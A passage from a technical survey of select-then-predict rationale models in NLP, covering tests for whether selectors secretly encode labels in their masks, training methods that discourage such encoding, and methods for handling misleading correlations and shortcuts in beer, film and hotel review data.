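The counts from the rationales predicted the decision better in every case, by 1 to 7 percentage points. However, on AG News, counts from the full text (first column) reached 41.4%, when guessing would give 25%, so the test results partly reflect ordinary differences in how news stories on different topics use punctuation.

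Jacovi and Goldberg stress that if the label can be predicted from the mask alone, the predictor could be using that signal, but this doesn't prove that it is. The mask can also predict the label when the selector isn't encoding the prediction. For example, if unhappy reviewers tend to give their verdict in the last sentence, a good selector will pick late words in negative reviews. Some of the smaller gains over guessing may also arise because a model chooses one class more often than another. The test takes little compute and can flag possible encoding, but when the mask does predict the label, the rationales need a closer look.

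### Scoring selections with a separate evaluator

Jethani and colleagues proposed a more direct check, called EVAL-X, in which a model that has never seen the selector's code judges the rationales:

1. For each training text, flip a fair coin for every word and hide the word if the coin lands tails. Flip again each time the text comes up.
2. Train an evaluator to predict the true label from the words that remain.
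3. Give the evaluator the rationales from the model under test.
4. Compare the evaluator's accuracy with the model's own accuracy. A large drop suggests encoding.

The evaluator is trained on text masked by coin flips, which do not depend on the text or the label, so the masks contain no code for it to learn. With perfect training, it would output the true probability of each label given the visible words. Full stops appear in both high-rated and low-rated reviews, so a lone "." is no evidence of the rating, while "lovely amber colour" is still evidence of a high one. Training a new classifier on the rationales would not work as a check, because that classifier would learn the code.

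The table compares the accuracy of three joint methods with the evaluator's accuracy on their selections. Jethani and colleagues built the BASE-X model for comparison. The X-ray task is to recognize an enlarged heart.

| Data | Method | Model's own accuracy | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| Digits | INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Digits | BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
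| Chest X-rays | L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Chest X-rays | BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% |

For the single-pixel digit classifier, the evaluator did about as well as random guessing among the ten digits. The X-ray scores are also close to guessing, since about half the patients had the condition. By contrast, when the predictor had trained on random masks, accuracy on the digits dropped only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists also ranked the selections for 50 X-rays and preferred that model's to those of the joint methods.

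It is difficult to make the evaluator accurate for every subset of words. Jethani and colleagues checked its accuracy on the artificial datasets by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets of 11 features. The evaluator's scores were too low by at most 0.027 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Long texts are harder because training uses coin flips to decide which words to hide. In a 145-word review, this leaves about 72 words visible and practically never as few as 15, so the evaluator is barely trained on inputs as short as a typical rationale. A low score could then mean that the evaluator is bad at short inputs rather than that the selector encodes the prediction. Hiding more words during training should help.

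A high score is not conclusive either. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a rationale for each movie review from the words most typical, in the training data, of the label that a classifier had predicted. They did not check what the classifier had relied on. The classifier was right on 92.5% of the reviews, and the evaluator was right on 61.5% when given one word, 83.7% when given ten and 92.4% when given 100. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so rationales of ten or more words passed. The evaluator can predict the label from these words because they are associated with it, but they don't show how the classifier reached its decision.

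Puli and colleagues explain why EVAL-X can miss encoding. They prove that a selection with the best possible score never encodes. But a limit on the selection's length can make that score unattainable, and then a selection that encodes may score higher than one that doesn't.

One example has three yes-or-no features, a, b and c, each equally likely to be yes or no. If c is yes, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c is no, it matches b 90% of the time. A selector limited to one feature can use c to choose between a and b, showing whichever one the label depends on. This is encoding, because the choice reveals c. The evaluator doesn't account for how the feature was chosen, so it gives the label that matches the visible feature a probability of only 70%. It still predicts that label and is right 90% of the time, the highest accuracy possible with all three features. A selector that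 always shows a does not encode, and the evaluator is then right only 70% of the time.

To fix this, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty measures how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond what the selected words reveal, and it is zero only if the selection does not encode. They proved that, for any given encoding selection, a large enough weight on the penalty makes every non-encoding selection score higher. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, where higher scores are better, plain EVAL-X scored two encoding selections at −0.41 and a non-encoding one at −0.61. With the penalty, the encoding selections fell to −0.87 and −1.30, while the non-encoding one stayed at −0.61. The method, called STRIPE-X, needs another trained model to estimate the penalty, and errors in that estimate can make a non-encoding selection appear to encode.

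## Training methods that discourage encoding

Encoding helps the selector only if the predictor learns to decode the selection. Most methods therefore change what the predictor is trained on or reduce the selector's reward for leaving evidence out of the rationale. A few try to prevent encoding entirely, which restricts how the selector can choose words.

### Training the selector against the complement

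When the selector signals a high rating with a lone full stop, "lovely amber colour" stays in the complement. Yu and colleagues used this as a training signal in 2019. They added a third network, the complement predictor, which guesses the label from the words left out, and called the design a three-player game. Each predictor learns to guess as well as it can from its own part of the text. The selector minimizes

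loss = Lp + λg × max(Lp − Lc + h, 0) + penalties for excess words and pieces

Lp is the predictor's loss and Lc is the complement predictor's. Each is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The middle term is zero only if Lc exceeds Lp by at least the margin h.

Suppose the review in the running example is in the positive class, λg is 1 and h is 0.5. The probabilities below are invented, and both selections are within the length limit.

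| Selected | Probability from the rationale | Lp | Probability from the complement | Lc | Middle term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "." | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| "lovely amber colour" | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.16 |

Without the middle term, selecting the full stop would give the lower loss. In practice, the losses are averaged over many reviews. Yu and colleagues trained the selector with the score-function method and replaced the two prediction losses with accuracies, which keep the rewards within a fixed range. They also proved that a sufficient, comprehensive and compact selection minimizes the loss if both predictors are powerful enough.

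They tested the game on the appearance-only reviews with eight-word rationales, using selectors that did and did not receive a label predicted from the full text. For the models without a third player, they trained a separate classifier on the complement. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | From the rationale | From the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Full text selected | 87.1 | 51.3 |
| Random words selected | 74.3 | 83.1 |
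| Basic design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Basic design with third player | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector told the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Selector told the predicted label, with third player | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The selector with access to the predicted label looks excellent by accuracy alone, but its complement was more informative than the complement of a random selection, so it had removed almost none of the evidence. Adding the third player lowered complement accuracy by 12.2 points and rationale accuracy by 1.7 points. Complement accuracy was still 73.6%, far above the 51.3% that a classifier gets from an empty complement. Much of the evidence stayed outside the rationale, partly because eight words cannot hold all of it.

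Yu and colleagues also found this difference when they showed people only the unselected words and asked for the sentiment. Readers guessed correctly 63.5% of the time with the basic design and 58.0% with the full method. They said the words were not enough to tell 43.5% of the time with the basic design and 54.0% with the full method.

The game catches many codes, because the complement has gaps where the selected words were. If the selector picks the first word for one class and the last word for the other, the complement shows the same pattern. However, a selector can still add a cue to a complete rationale. Suppose it selects everything about the beer's appearance plus one more word, "the" in high-rated reviews and "a" in low-rated ones. The complement predictor sees only a gap where the article was, but the predictor that sees the rationale can infer the rating from the article. The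 loss even favors the cue, because a lower Lp also widens the difference between the two predictors. Such a rationale would meet all three conditions, and few readers would notice the extra word.

### Sharing one text encoder

The predictor in the basic design tends to learn faster than the selector, so it can fit bad selections before the selector has improved. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, tried different learning rates for the two networks. The rationales were best when the predictor learned at about a fifth of the selector's rate, but finding the right balance takes a lot of tuning. Their method, folded rationalization (FR), gives the two networks the same encoder, the part that turns words into internal representations:

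1. The encoder, a small recurrent network, reads the full review.
2. A single linear layer turns each word's representation into a selection probability, and Gumbel-softmax draws the mask.
3. The same encoder, with the same weights, reads the selected words.
4. Another linear layer predicts the label from the result.

Because the encoder also learns from full texts, it is less likely to adapt to the fragments an untrained selector passes on. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that a fully trained FR model must give the same prediction for any two rationales made only of uninformative words, so it could not use "." and "," as a code. They acknowledge that this argument assumes ideal training. They also infer that two representations are equal because they lead to the same mask. This step is weak because the linear layer reduces hundreds of numbers to one probability, and different representations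 can give the same probability.

The experimental results are stronger than the proof. F1 against human-marked passages rose from 72.3 to 82.8 for appearance, with about 18% of the words selected, and from 58.1 to 73.4 for aroma, with about 15% selected. For palate it barely changed (65.5 to 67.0).

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested more directly how FR performs when the selector has learned to encode the label. They trained the selector to signal the label by selecting or skipping the first token of each review. They stopped this pretraining at different levels of accuracy before starting normal training on palate ratings. All figures are percentages.

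| Accuracy of the planted code | Basic design: accuracy | Basic design: F1 | FR: accuracy | FR: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted code | 90.0 | 65.5 | 89.7 | 67.0 |
| About 63 | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| About 71 | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
| About 76 | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

With the strongest code, the basic design still predicted 87.6% of the labels correctly, although its rationales had almost nothing to do with palate. FR largely recovered, but its F1 was still 16 points lower than without the code.

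FR can also fail when no code has been planted. In one hotel review rated for cleanliness, it selected words about the breakfast and the friendly staff. Brinner and Zarrieß extended the sharing by using one transformer for every role, but their classifier reads the full text.

### Attacking the predictor

Liu and colleagues (2025) look for codes by trying to exploit them. If the predictor has learned that "." means a high rating, a second selector can pick the full stop from a low-rated review and flip the prediction. Their method, A2I, adds this second selector, the attacker, and alternates between two updates:

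1. The attacker learns to pick words that make the current predictor output the wrong class.
2. The selector and predictor train as usual. The predictor also learns to output 50% for each class when it receives the attacker's words.

With two classes, the predictor's loss is

H(true label, prediction from the rationale) + H([0.5, 0.5], prediction from the attacker's words)

where H is cross-entropy. The extra term does not update the selector, which benefits only indirectly, from better feedback.

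The attacker might pick real evidence. In the running review, "thin head" is a real reason for a lower rating, and training would then push the predictor to treat it as neutral. Liu and colleagues argue that real evidence for a class should appear at least as often in texts of that class as in others. They prove that, if so, the predictor still assigns that class at least 75% confidence when given the evidence.

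The earlier figures for "lovely" (30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones) illustrate this. If the selector and attacker pick the word whenever they can, the predictor's target is 1 in the positive reviews and 0.5 in the negative ones. The average target is then (0.30 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5) / 0.35, or about 0.93.

The attacker makes encoding less rewarding but not impossible. If the selector picks a full stop in every positive review and the attacker picks one in every negative review, the average target is 0.75, so the full stop still gives the right class. Words such as "lovely" allow more confident predictions, however, so the selector now has a reason to prefer them.

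On the beer reviews with about 10% of the words selected, the attacker raised F1 for both the basic design and FR.

| Aspect | Basic design | Basic design with attacker | FR | FR with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |

F1 also rose for all three aspects at selection rates of 20% and 30%. With only one random seed, the smaller gains could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for a gain in every setting.

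Liu and colleagues also measured how often the attacker flipped the prediction when about 20% of the words were selected. It succeeded very often against the basic design and about 50% of the time against a predictor trained with the extra term, roughly the rate expected if its words gave the predictor no information. An attacker can also succeed by picking real evidence for the other class, so the high rate against the basic design is weaker evidence of a code than it seems.

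None of these methods is guaranteed to work in trained models. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Zheng and colleagues argued that some of the earlier fixes are not guaranteed to prevent degeneration.

### Separating the predictor from the selector

Jethani and colleagues (2021) never train the predictor on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn a code from them. Their method, REAL-X, trains the predictor the way EVAL-X trains its evaluator, on texts with each word hidden at random with probability one half. The selector then learns to pick a few words from which this predictor can guess the label. The predictor cannot use a lone full stop to guess the label, so the selector gains nothing by using one as a code.

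On the artificial datasets where one feature decides which others matter, REAL-X always selected that feature, unlike the joint methods. It also found 94% to 98% of all the features that mattered, compared with 76% to 85% for a joint model trained the same way.

REAL-X's predictor has the same difficulty with short selections as the EVAL-X evaluator, so the selector may add words to compensate. On the artificial data, between 2.6% and 10.7% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 1.6% for the joint model.

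Ellinson and colleagues (2026) say that REAL-X prevents leaks, but Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024) showed that it still leaks under their stricter definition. They built a problem with ten yes-or-no inputs and calculated the lowest error possible without a leak for each number of selected inputs. REAL-X and three other methods had errors below that limit.

In REAL-X, the predictor cannot learn what the selector's masks mean, but the selector still processes the whole text before choosing words. It can select "terrible" from a remark about the writer's day because "not great" appears elsewhere in the review. REAL-X also trains its selector to maximize essentially the EVAL-X score, so it has the weakness that Puli and colleagues found in that score under a length limit.

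### Choosing words without seeing the rest

To rule out leaks in the stricter sense, the selector must not read a word before selecting it. Oosterhuis and colleagues built such a method, called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR):

1. Every word starts hidden.
2. The selector reads the words revealed so far and decides whether to stop.
3. If it continues, it chooses one or more further positions to reveal. It cannot hide a word again.
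4. When it stops, or reaches a maximum number of steps, the predictor classifies the text from the revealed words.

The selector never reads the words that remain hidden, so they cannot influence which words it selects. The probability of a selection therefore depends only on the selected words, which is the condition for having no leak. This guarantee holds however well the networks are trained.

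The selector makes its first choice before any word is revealed, so it must choose the first position in the same way for every text. This method would suit reviews that open with the beer's appearance, as the running example does. The selector could always reveal the first word and, if that word is "lovely", continue to "amber" and "colour" and then stop. But if a review opened with "bought this in March", "bought" would stay in the rationale, because SUWR cannot drop a word that turns out to be useless. The selector also cannot detect "cardboard" at the end of the review until it reveals that position.

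Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that if a method without leaks may select only one feature, and every combination of feature values can occur, its choice cannot depend on the input. A better algorithm would therefore not remove the restriction. SUWR also runs the selector again at every step, and selecting 10% of a 145-word review one word at a time would take about 15 steps.

On artificial data with 11 features, SUWR predicted held-out examples better than four earlier methods, including REAL-X. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest this is because a selector that can leak has more ways to overfit. On small images of clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six patches of nine pixels than a method that uses the same ten patches for every image. Oosterhuis and colleagues did not test SUWR on text, where having to choose the first words without seeing any of the input is probably a bigger handicap,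 because the same position holds a different kind of word in each review.

Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training but hides the mask from the predictor. It replaces unselected values with random draws from the data instead of a blank. Each mask value ranges from 0 to 1, and the predictor receives a blend of the real value and the random one. In the artificial data where one feature decides which others matter, it identified that feature in 100% of cases in the median run, compared with about 51% for the joint method INVASE. Training and testing took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X.

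According to Ellinson and colleagues, leaks are impossible if the mask contains only 0s and 1s and the random values fit the selected ones. The working version meets neither condition, because it uses blended masks and draws each replacement independently. Their tests showed no sign of leaks but did not include text. Text is a hard case for independent draws, because a network trained on English can often detect random words that do not fit their neighbors and could then recover the mask.

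### Pretrained encoders

Large pretrained encoders have generally done worse than small recurrent networks, and the basic design's low precision with BERT on the beer reviews fits this pattern. Liu and colleagues quote an F1 on appearance of 20.0 with BERT and report 48.8 from their own run with a recurrent network, though the setups may differ. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan and Yu, 2025) gives 25.2 for the BERT version and credits the same paper. For aroma, it reports an F1 of 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 with three layers and 32.0 with BERT.

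The BERT model with an F1 of 25.2 still predicted 91.5% of the appearance labels correctly, so the high accuracies that Dai and Goebel reported for BERT do not show whether its rationales are good. Yuan and Yu also found that in 47.7% of the aroma test reviews, the BERT model predicted the correct label even though it had selected at most 20% of the marked words and over 30% of its selection was punctuation or function words such as "of".

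Yuan and Yu trace the selection of meaningless tokens to how transformers process text. In every layer, each word's representation takes in information from the other words. They measured how much the representations within a text differ from each other in BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, and found much smaller differences in the last layer than in earlier ones. A selector that works from the last layer therefore has trouble distinguishing a meaningful word such as "lovely" from a comma, and it picks many meaningless tokens early in training. The predictor is powerful enough to fit these tokens anyway, which reinforces these selections.

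PLMR uses the first seven of BERT's 12 layers to select the words and the remaining five to predict the label. The last two selecting layers discard irrelevant words in stages, so that these words stop influencing the others. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, and a loss term penalizes rationales that yield worse predictions than the full text does.

The table compares F1 at a selection rate of about 10%. Yuan and Yu report two sets of results for PLMR, one alongside other BERT methods and one alongside recurrent networks, and the two sets differ by up to 13 points. The two comparisons probably used different experimental setups.

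| Aspect | Best earlier BERT method | PLMR, same comparison | Best recurrent method | PLMR, same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 39.0 | 56.8 | 63.9 | 70.0 |
| Aroma | 49.1 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| Palate | 38.1 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 56.6 |

PLMR did better than the earlier methods in both comparisons. Removing the term that compares the rationale with the full text lowered F1 by only 1.8 to 4.5 points, so most of the gain over earlier BERT methods seems to come from selecting in the early layers. A version of BERT with twice as many layers did no better than the standard one, with an F1 for appearance of 88.3 against 89.0 when about 20% of the words were selected. The attacker of Liu and colleagues helped BERT less. Adding it to FR raised F1 for appearance from 26.4 to 33.6, far below the 57.7 that the same combination reached with a recurrent network.

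When one model is split in this way, the predicting layers have to start again from the selected words themselves. By the seventh layer, the representation of "lovely" already contains information from the rest of the review. If the predicting layers received that representation, they would also receive information about words the selector left out, and the rationale would no longer show everything the prediction was based on.

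## Correlations in the data that mislead the selector

A rationale can predict the label without any hidden code and still contain no reason for it. Drinkers who like a beer's look also tend to like its smell, so a selector trained on appearance ratings may pick words about the smell, and the predictor will usually be right. This correlation is already in the reviews. A separate problem is that the selection process can create correlations of its own, which according to Liu and colleagues can happen even in clean data.

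*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a beer review whose writer could smell only a whiff of malty cherry because the bar was smoky. The basic select-then-predict design correctly predicted the positive aroma label, but it selected only words about how the beer felt in the mouth.

### Removing the correlated reviews

The average correlation of 63.5% between two beer ratings hides stronger ones, such as 79.1% between taste and the overall score. Lei and colleagues picked their less correlated training reviews separately for each aspect:

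1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the aspect's rating from the review's other four ratings.
2. Pick the reviews for which the regression is furthest off.
3. Stop when the correlation among the picked reviews starts to rise sharply.

Suppose the writer of the running review gave the beer 0.8 for appearance, 0.2 for smell and about 0.4 for everything else. The regression might predict 0.4 for appearance, and this large error would put the review in the training set. A review with 0.8 for every aspect would not be included.

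The procedure kept only 5% to 6% of the reviews for each aspect. It failed for taste, which still had a correlation above 50% with the overall score, so Lei and colleagues left taste out of their rationale experiments. The procedure also needs a rating for each factor that might mislead the model, so the regression can't be run on film reviews that have only one star rating each.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, trained the basic design on reviews picked for their high correlations. Only 13.5% of the words in its 20-word rationales for appearance were about appearance, compared with about 18% for words picked at random. The model still predicted 77.7% of the validation labels correctly. They trained on only 10,000 reviews, so the correlations may not explain the whole failure, but the high precision that Lei and colleagues reported in 2016 clearly depended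 partly on which reviews they kept.

### An objective that cannot separate causes from companions

Most select-then-predict methods share an objective called maximum mutual information (MMI). The mutual information between a rationale Z and a label Y is the amount by which seeing the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any words, and H(Y | Z) is what remains after seeing the rationale. The selection cannot change H(Y), so training only has to minimize H(Y | Z), using the predictor's loss as an approximation of it.

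The objective doesn't account for why the words go with the label. Chang and colleagues show this with a review that has three comments, each positive or negative. The smell comment and the overall comment each match the smell rating 90% of the time, the latter because the drinker's opinion of the smell influences the overall verdict. The palate comment agrees with the other two when they agree and is random when they differ, so it also matches the rating 90% of the time (0.81 + 0.09). Each comment has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the rating, so the objective gives no reason to pick the smell comment over the other two.

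Liu, Wang and colleagues give an example in which the taste comment predicts the smell rating, but less accurately than the smell comment does. Smell and taste comments are each positive 90% of the time for a beer from a good brand and 10% of the time for one from a bad brand. The smell rating matches the smell comment 90% of the time. The taste and smell comments then agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the taste comment matches the smell rating with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) uses the same numbers for taste and appearance.

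In the brand example, the smell comment has more mutual information than the taste comment, so the objective is right, but the selector and predictor can interlock on taste comments during training. Better training could fix this. In the example with three equal comments, even perfect training on the labels would leave the choice to chance, so the researcher needs other information.

### Comparing environments

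Chang and colleagues get this information by splitting the training data into environments, groups in which the comments are distributed differently, such as reviews of different brands. They assume that the true reason relates to the label in the same way in every environment. Suppose a second brand gets a positive smell comment 60% of the time instead of 50%. The smell comment still matches the smell rating 90% of the time, but a positive overall comment now goes with a positive rating 92.6% of the time, and a negative one with a negative rating 86.7% of the time.

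Their method, INVRAT, has two predictors. One sees only the rationale, and the other also sees which environment the review came from. The selector minimizes

loss = L1 + λ × max(L1 − L2, 0) + penalties for length and switches

where L1 is the loss of the predictor that doesn't know the environment and L2 the loss of the one that does. If knowing the environment improves the prediction, the rationale's link with the label must vary between environments, and the selector's loss goes up.

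This signal can be very weak. If both brands in the example supply the same number of reviews, L1 is 0.3251 for the smell comment and 0.3239 for the overall comment, so the wrong comment looks slightly better. Knowing the brand lowers the loss by 0.0012 for the overall comment and doesn't change it for the smell comment. The smell comment therefore scores better only when λ is about 1 or more, and ordinary training noise would be larger than such a difference. To be useful, environments have to differ much more than these two brands do.

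Chang and colleagues created a misleading correlation in IMDB film reviews by adding commas and full stops, so that in training a comma usually meant a positive review and a full stop a negative one. The mark matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test reviews. The basic design selected the added marks in 78.2% of the test reviews and had an accuracy of 72.3%. INVRAT never selected them and had an accuracy of 87.1%.

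The beer review experiment reversed Lei and colleagues' use of regression, selecting the reviews whose ratings were most alike. The quarter of the reviews with the smallest prediction errors formed one environment, and the next quarter formed the other. The table gives F1 against human-marked text for 20-word rationales.

| Aspect | Basic design | Three-player game | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
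| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

The three-player game, which penalizes leaving evidence in the unselected words, hardly helped. Validation accuracy differed by less than five points between the methods for every aspect, so a researcher could not have used it to decide which selector to trust.

The method needs environments in which the misleading link varies. In the IMDB test, the researchers knew how to split the data because they had created the link themselves, and in the beer test they again needed the ratings for the other aspects. Liu, Wang and colleagues object that this requires prior knowledge that is usually missing, and they cite a theoretical result that hardly any split can remove every misleading feature. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same design to toxic comments.

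### Adjusting for a hidden cause

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Rationalization*, try to avoid using environments. Their example is a court case in which a man punches another in a quarrel, and the victim falls, hits his head and dies. The correct charge is manslaughter, but intentional homicide is the more common charge, and cases with that charge often contain words about violence and death. A model that learns to select those words can skip the passages that point to negligence and predict the wrong charge.

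They blame a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the text and the rationale, and similarly the rationale and the label. In the beer reviews, the brand's reputation could play this part. A standard correction in causal statistics, called backdoor adjustment, makes a separate estimate for each value c of the confounder and averages them according to how common each value is:

P(rationale | do(text)) = Σ P(rationale | text, c) × P(c)

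The "do" means that the formula estimates the effect of the text without the hidden confounder's influence on it. Since nobody has recorded the confounder, Yue and colleagues use the class labels in its place. Their model, Inter-RAT, stores one vector for each class. For each word, it mixes these vectors according to the word's similarity to each class and the frequency of the class, and the selector uses the result to decide whether to keep the word. The predictor makes a similar adjustment, because the selector adds misleading words when the target length is longer than the real rationale.

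Class labels are a crude substitute for the factors that might affect a review, such as the brand or the drinker's mood, because with only two classes they all become "positive" or "negative".

Liu, Wang and colleagues note that in their brand example, the taste comment adds no information about the smell rating once the smell comment is known. Their method, MCD, therefore trains the selector so that the unselected words add nothing to the prediction. The predictor learns from both full texts and rationales, and the selector minimizes the difference between the predictions from each, along with the usual penalties. They prove that if the unselected words add nothing, the rationale contains every direct cause of the label.

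The converse, that the rest of the text adds nothing useful once the rationale contains all the direct causes of the label, assumes that the label has no effect on the text. Chang and colleagues assume that the label does affect the overall comment. The drinkers both wrote the reviews and gave the ratings, so it is hard to say which came first.

MCD (minimum conditional dependence) is also closer to MMI than its name suggests. The information about the label that the unselected words add is I(Y; full text) − I(Y; Z). The selection cannot change the first term, so minimizing the difference maximizes I(Y; Z), which is MMI's objective. With ideal networks, both would pick the same words. Any gain from MCD must come from training, where its predictor also learns from full texts and so depends less on an untrained selector's choices.

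The table gives F1 for models trained on the full, correlated beer data, with about 20% of the words selected. FR is the earlier method in which the selector and predictor share one text encoder.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 42.0 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| HardKuma | 67.0 | 44.5 | 17.7 |
| INVRAT | 62.8 | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| Inter-RAT | 68.6 | 52.8 | 36.4 |
| FR | 79.6 | 65.2 | 45.3 |
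| MCD | 82.3 | 72.8 | 50.5 |

The first four rows are Yue and colleagues' results, and the last two come from the MCD experiments. FR was designed to address encoding, yet it beat both methods that target correlations in the data. Stable training may therefore matter more here than a causal correction. INVRAT did worse than the basic design on aroma, although it did better in Chang and colleagues' own test. Yue and colleagues could not reproduce that test exactly because the data split was unavailable.

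### Rewarding the words the network responds to

Later results cast more doubt on Inter-RAT. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, ran it with its original settings except for the rationale length. Its F1 was 51.4 for appearance and 59.0 for aroma, compared with 66.5 and 65.8 for the basic design.

Their own method, N2R, drops mutual information from the selector's training, but for a different reason. If a review says that the food is delicious and that the writer likes it very much, either half is enough to predict the label, so a selector that has found one half gains almost nothing by adding the other. To measure this, they took the words that people had marked for aroma and replaced some of them with random words from the same review. As the share of marked words increased, the loss of a trained predictor fell quickly up to about 60% and slowly after that.

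N2R trains the selector to maximize the length of the vector that the predictor computes from each rationale before classifying it. Only the predictor learns from the labels. Its trained weights respond only to certain directions, so the vector is long for evidence the predictor has learned to use and close to zero for unfamiliar material. In the same experiment, the vector's length did not level off but grew faster and faster as the share of genuine words rose.

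With about 15% of the words selected, N2R's mean F1 over five seeds was 72.7 for appearance and 68.7 for aroma. Training the selector on both the length and the usual loss raised these scores to 75.2 and 71.3. On hotel reviews, N2R scored 48.6 for service and 39.8 for cleanliness, compared with 46.8 and 35.6 for the basic design. With BERT and 10% of the words, N2R scored 49.9 for appearance, compared with 25.2 for the basic design, 36.7 for INVRAT, and 39.0 for the method from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023), which penalizes misleading links by testing altered rationales.

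However, N2R does not prevent correlated aspects from misleading the selector. If the predictor has learned to use praise for the smell when it predicts appearance, that praise will also produce a long vector.

### Learning the shortcuts from marked texts

Human marks can reveal which words mislead a particular model. Yue and colleagues (2024) look for such words, which they call shortcuts, in the quarter of the training texts that people have marked:

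1. Train the basic design on the unmarked texts.
2. Run it on the marked texts.
3. Treat any run of three or more words that the model selected and the annotators did not as a shortcut.
4. Train the predictor to give every class the same probability when it receives only a shortcut.

In the paper's example, the model labels a film review negative and selects as its rationale the statement that the film received a lukewarm response on review sites. Other people's reviews predict this writer's opinion but are not a reason for it. In a second version of the method, a small network learns to imitate the internal representations of shortcuts, so that the correction also applies to texts in which shortcuts are not marked.

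This version had a higher F1 against human marks than the basic model trained on the same share of marks. The gain was 4.2 points on movie reviews, 6.2 on Evidence Inference and 6.3 on FEVER, but less than 2 on MultiRC and BoolQ. Adding training texts in which shortcuts were replaced with other words raised F1 on movie reviews by another 2.8 points, almost to the level of the model trained with marks on every text, but lowered F1 on MultiRC from 57.0 to 53.1.

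The method counts every selected word that annotators left unmarked as a mistake, but annotators rarely mark every relevant word. If an annotator marked only "lovely amber colour" and the model also selected ", thin head", the method would treat those three tokens as a shortcut. The predictor would then learn to ignore a fair criticism of the beer's appearance.

### Whether selection makes classifiers more robust

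A classifier that reads only words that are good reasons for the label should keep working when misleading correlations in the data change. Liu, Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, for the view that training on rationales can make a predictor more robust by removing harmful material.

The experiments above support this only when something steers the selector away from shortcuts. On IMDB, the basic design relied on the inserted punctuation and did badly once its link to the label reversed. Chang and colleagues did not train an ordinary classifier for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether selection hurt performance. It could have, because a classifier that reads the full text may learn a misleading cue and still use the other evidence, but a selector that picks the cue can discard the rest.

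Yue and colleagues also tested models trained on IMDB, a set of movie reviews by ordinary viewers. The basic design scored 85.3 on IMDB but 45.3 on SST-2, the two-class Treebank of short reviews by professional critics, and the SST-2 score varied by about 8 points between runs. When the real reasons were marked in a quarter of the training texts, the scores rose to 89.5 and 75.9, a much larger gain on the unfamiliar reviews.

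### Testing shortcuts by editing them out

A pattern can predict the label in the data without the classifier using it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether ordinary classifiers that read the full text use such patterns. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for a text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. The language model then edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and a second model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, it was using the pattern. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

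On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the search found ten patterns, such as heavy word overlap between the sentences. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar network, used six. Neither network used the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it had an odds ratio of 10 for its label. On SST-2 and IMDB, BERT used none of the 13 testable patterns.

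Retraining with the confirmed patterns raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on HANS, a test set in which word overlap is misleading. On a dataset of online comments, retraining raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier method that needed hand-labeled groups reached 70.1%.

The editing test would also suit a rationale model. A researcher could change "smells of wet cardboard" to "smells of fresh hops" and check whether the predicted appearance rating rises. Finding the problem automatically would be harder, because Ravuru and Srivastava's search finds only patterns simple enough for a short program to detect. They say it misses shortcuts based on topic or meaning, and praise for a beer's smell is probably one of these.

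## What select-then-predict guarantees and what it does not

Suppose a select-then-predict model gives the running review a high appearance rating, with "lovely amber colour" as the rationale. Changing "smells of wet cardboard" to "smells of fresh hops" could still change the rating, even though the predictor never received the words about the smell, because the selector takes the whole review as input. If the edit makes the selector choose different words, the predictor gets a different input and may output a different rating.

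The model computes two things in order:

mask = selector(full text)

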